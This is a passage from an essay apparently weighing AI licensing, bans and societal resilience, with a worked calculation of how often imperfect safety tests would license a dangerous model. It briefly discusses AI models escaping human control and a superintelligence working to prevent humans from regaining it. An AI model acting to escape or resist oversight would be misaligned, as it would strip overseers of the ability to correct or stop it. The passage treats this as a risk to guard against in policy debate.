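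Sacks had warned that voluntary review before release would turn into licensing. Events since June support him. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Amodei, too, has gone from supporting disclosure to supporting blocking powers in about a year, and he expects to want tougher measures if AI comes to resemble weaponisable nuclear material.

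But this objection holds only if the tighter rules are a mistake, and they may not be, given that developers have repeatedly lost control of their models. Sacks disagrees, and told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". He also overlooks an advantage of formal licensing for companies. An official who can delay a release informally can favour a friend or punish a critic without explaining why, whereas a licensing law can set deadlines, require written reasons and let the company appeal.

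### Licensing something that should be illegal

Campaigners for a ban make the opposite complaint, that a licence permits something nobody should do. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares frontier development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver needs to stop, not just slow down. He generously assumes that AI passes beyond human control after six more generations and that no progress happens during Anthropic's 14-day waits, which would still add only 84 days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

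Imperfect tests give this complaint more force. Suppose that a regulator's tests catch 90% of dangerous models. If developers submit ten dangerous models over the years, the chance that at least one gets a licence is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%.

With tests that catch 99%, it is still about 10%. A single mistake would be enough if the model permanently escaped human control.

Supporters of licensing can reply that lawmakers may set whatever standard they choose. If developers had to prove that people could control a superintelligence, and nobody knew how to prove it, the regulator would refuse every application. Such a law would have the same effect as the conditional prohibition the Future of Life Institute wants. VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI now favour something similar, with shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and proof of adequate safeguards before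 developers cross each new threshold.

The remaining difference is political. Companies would lobby a regulator every year to approve their models, and a new president could appoint officials who set an easier standard. A ban in statute is harder to relax because Congress would have to vote to change it. That would be a drawback if researchers found a safe method, since patients and businesses would have to wait for Congress.

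### Preparing for models that get through

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) put less weight on controlling the models. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They argue for reforming institutions, and they think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

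Resilience helps even when a regulator makes a mistake or a developer ignores the rules. If thieves stole the imagined model and used it to attack hospitals, a licence would be useless, but up-to-date software and tested backups would limit the damage. Resilience is also the main protection against models whose weights are already public. Sacks and Häggström could both support it because it requires no agreement about superintelligence.

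Early warning makes such preparation easier. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but VandeHei and Allen report that it alarmed cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group. The group could start work before anyone had a practical version of the attack. A law requiring developers to report such discoveries would let other defenders start early too.

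Resilience is a weaker answer to the fear that motivates a ban. The backups that restore a hospital's records would not restore human control over a superintelligence that was trying to prevent it. Kapoor and colleagues' approach is therefore most persuasive to people who expect dangers to arrive gradually enough for institutions to learn from them. Even ordinary defences take a lot of work. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems while it delayed its next model, and few hospitals or water companies have comparable staff or money.
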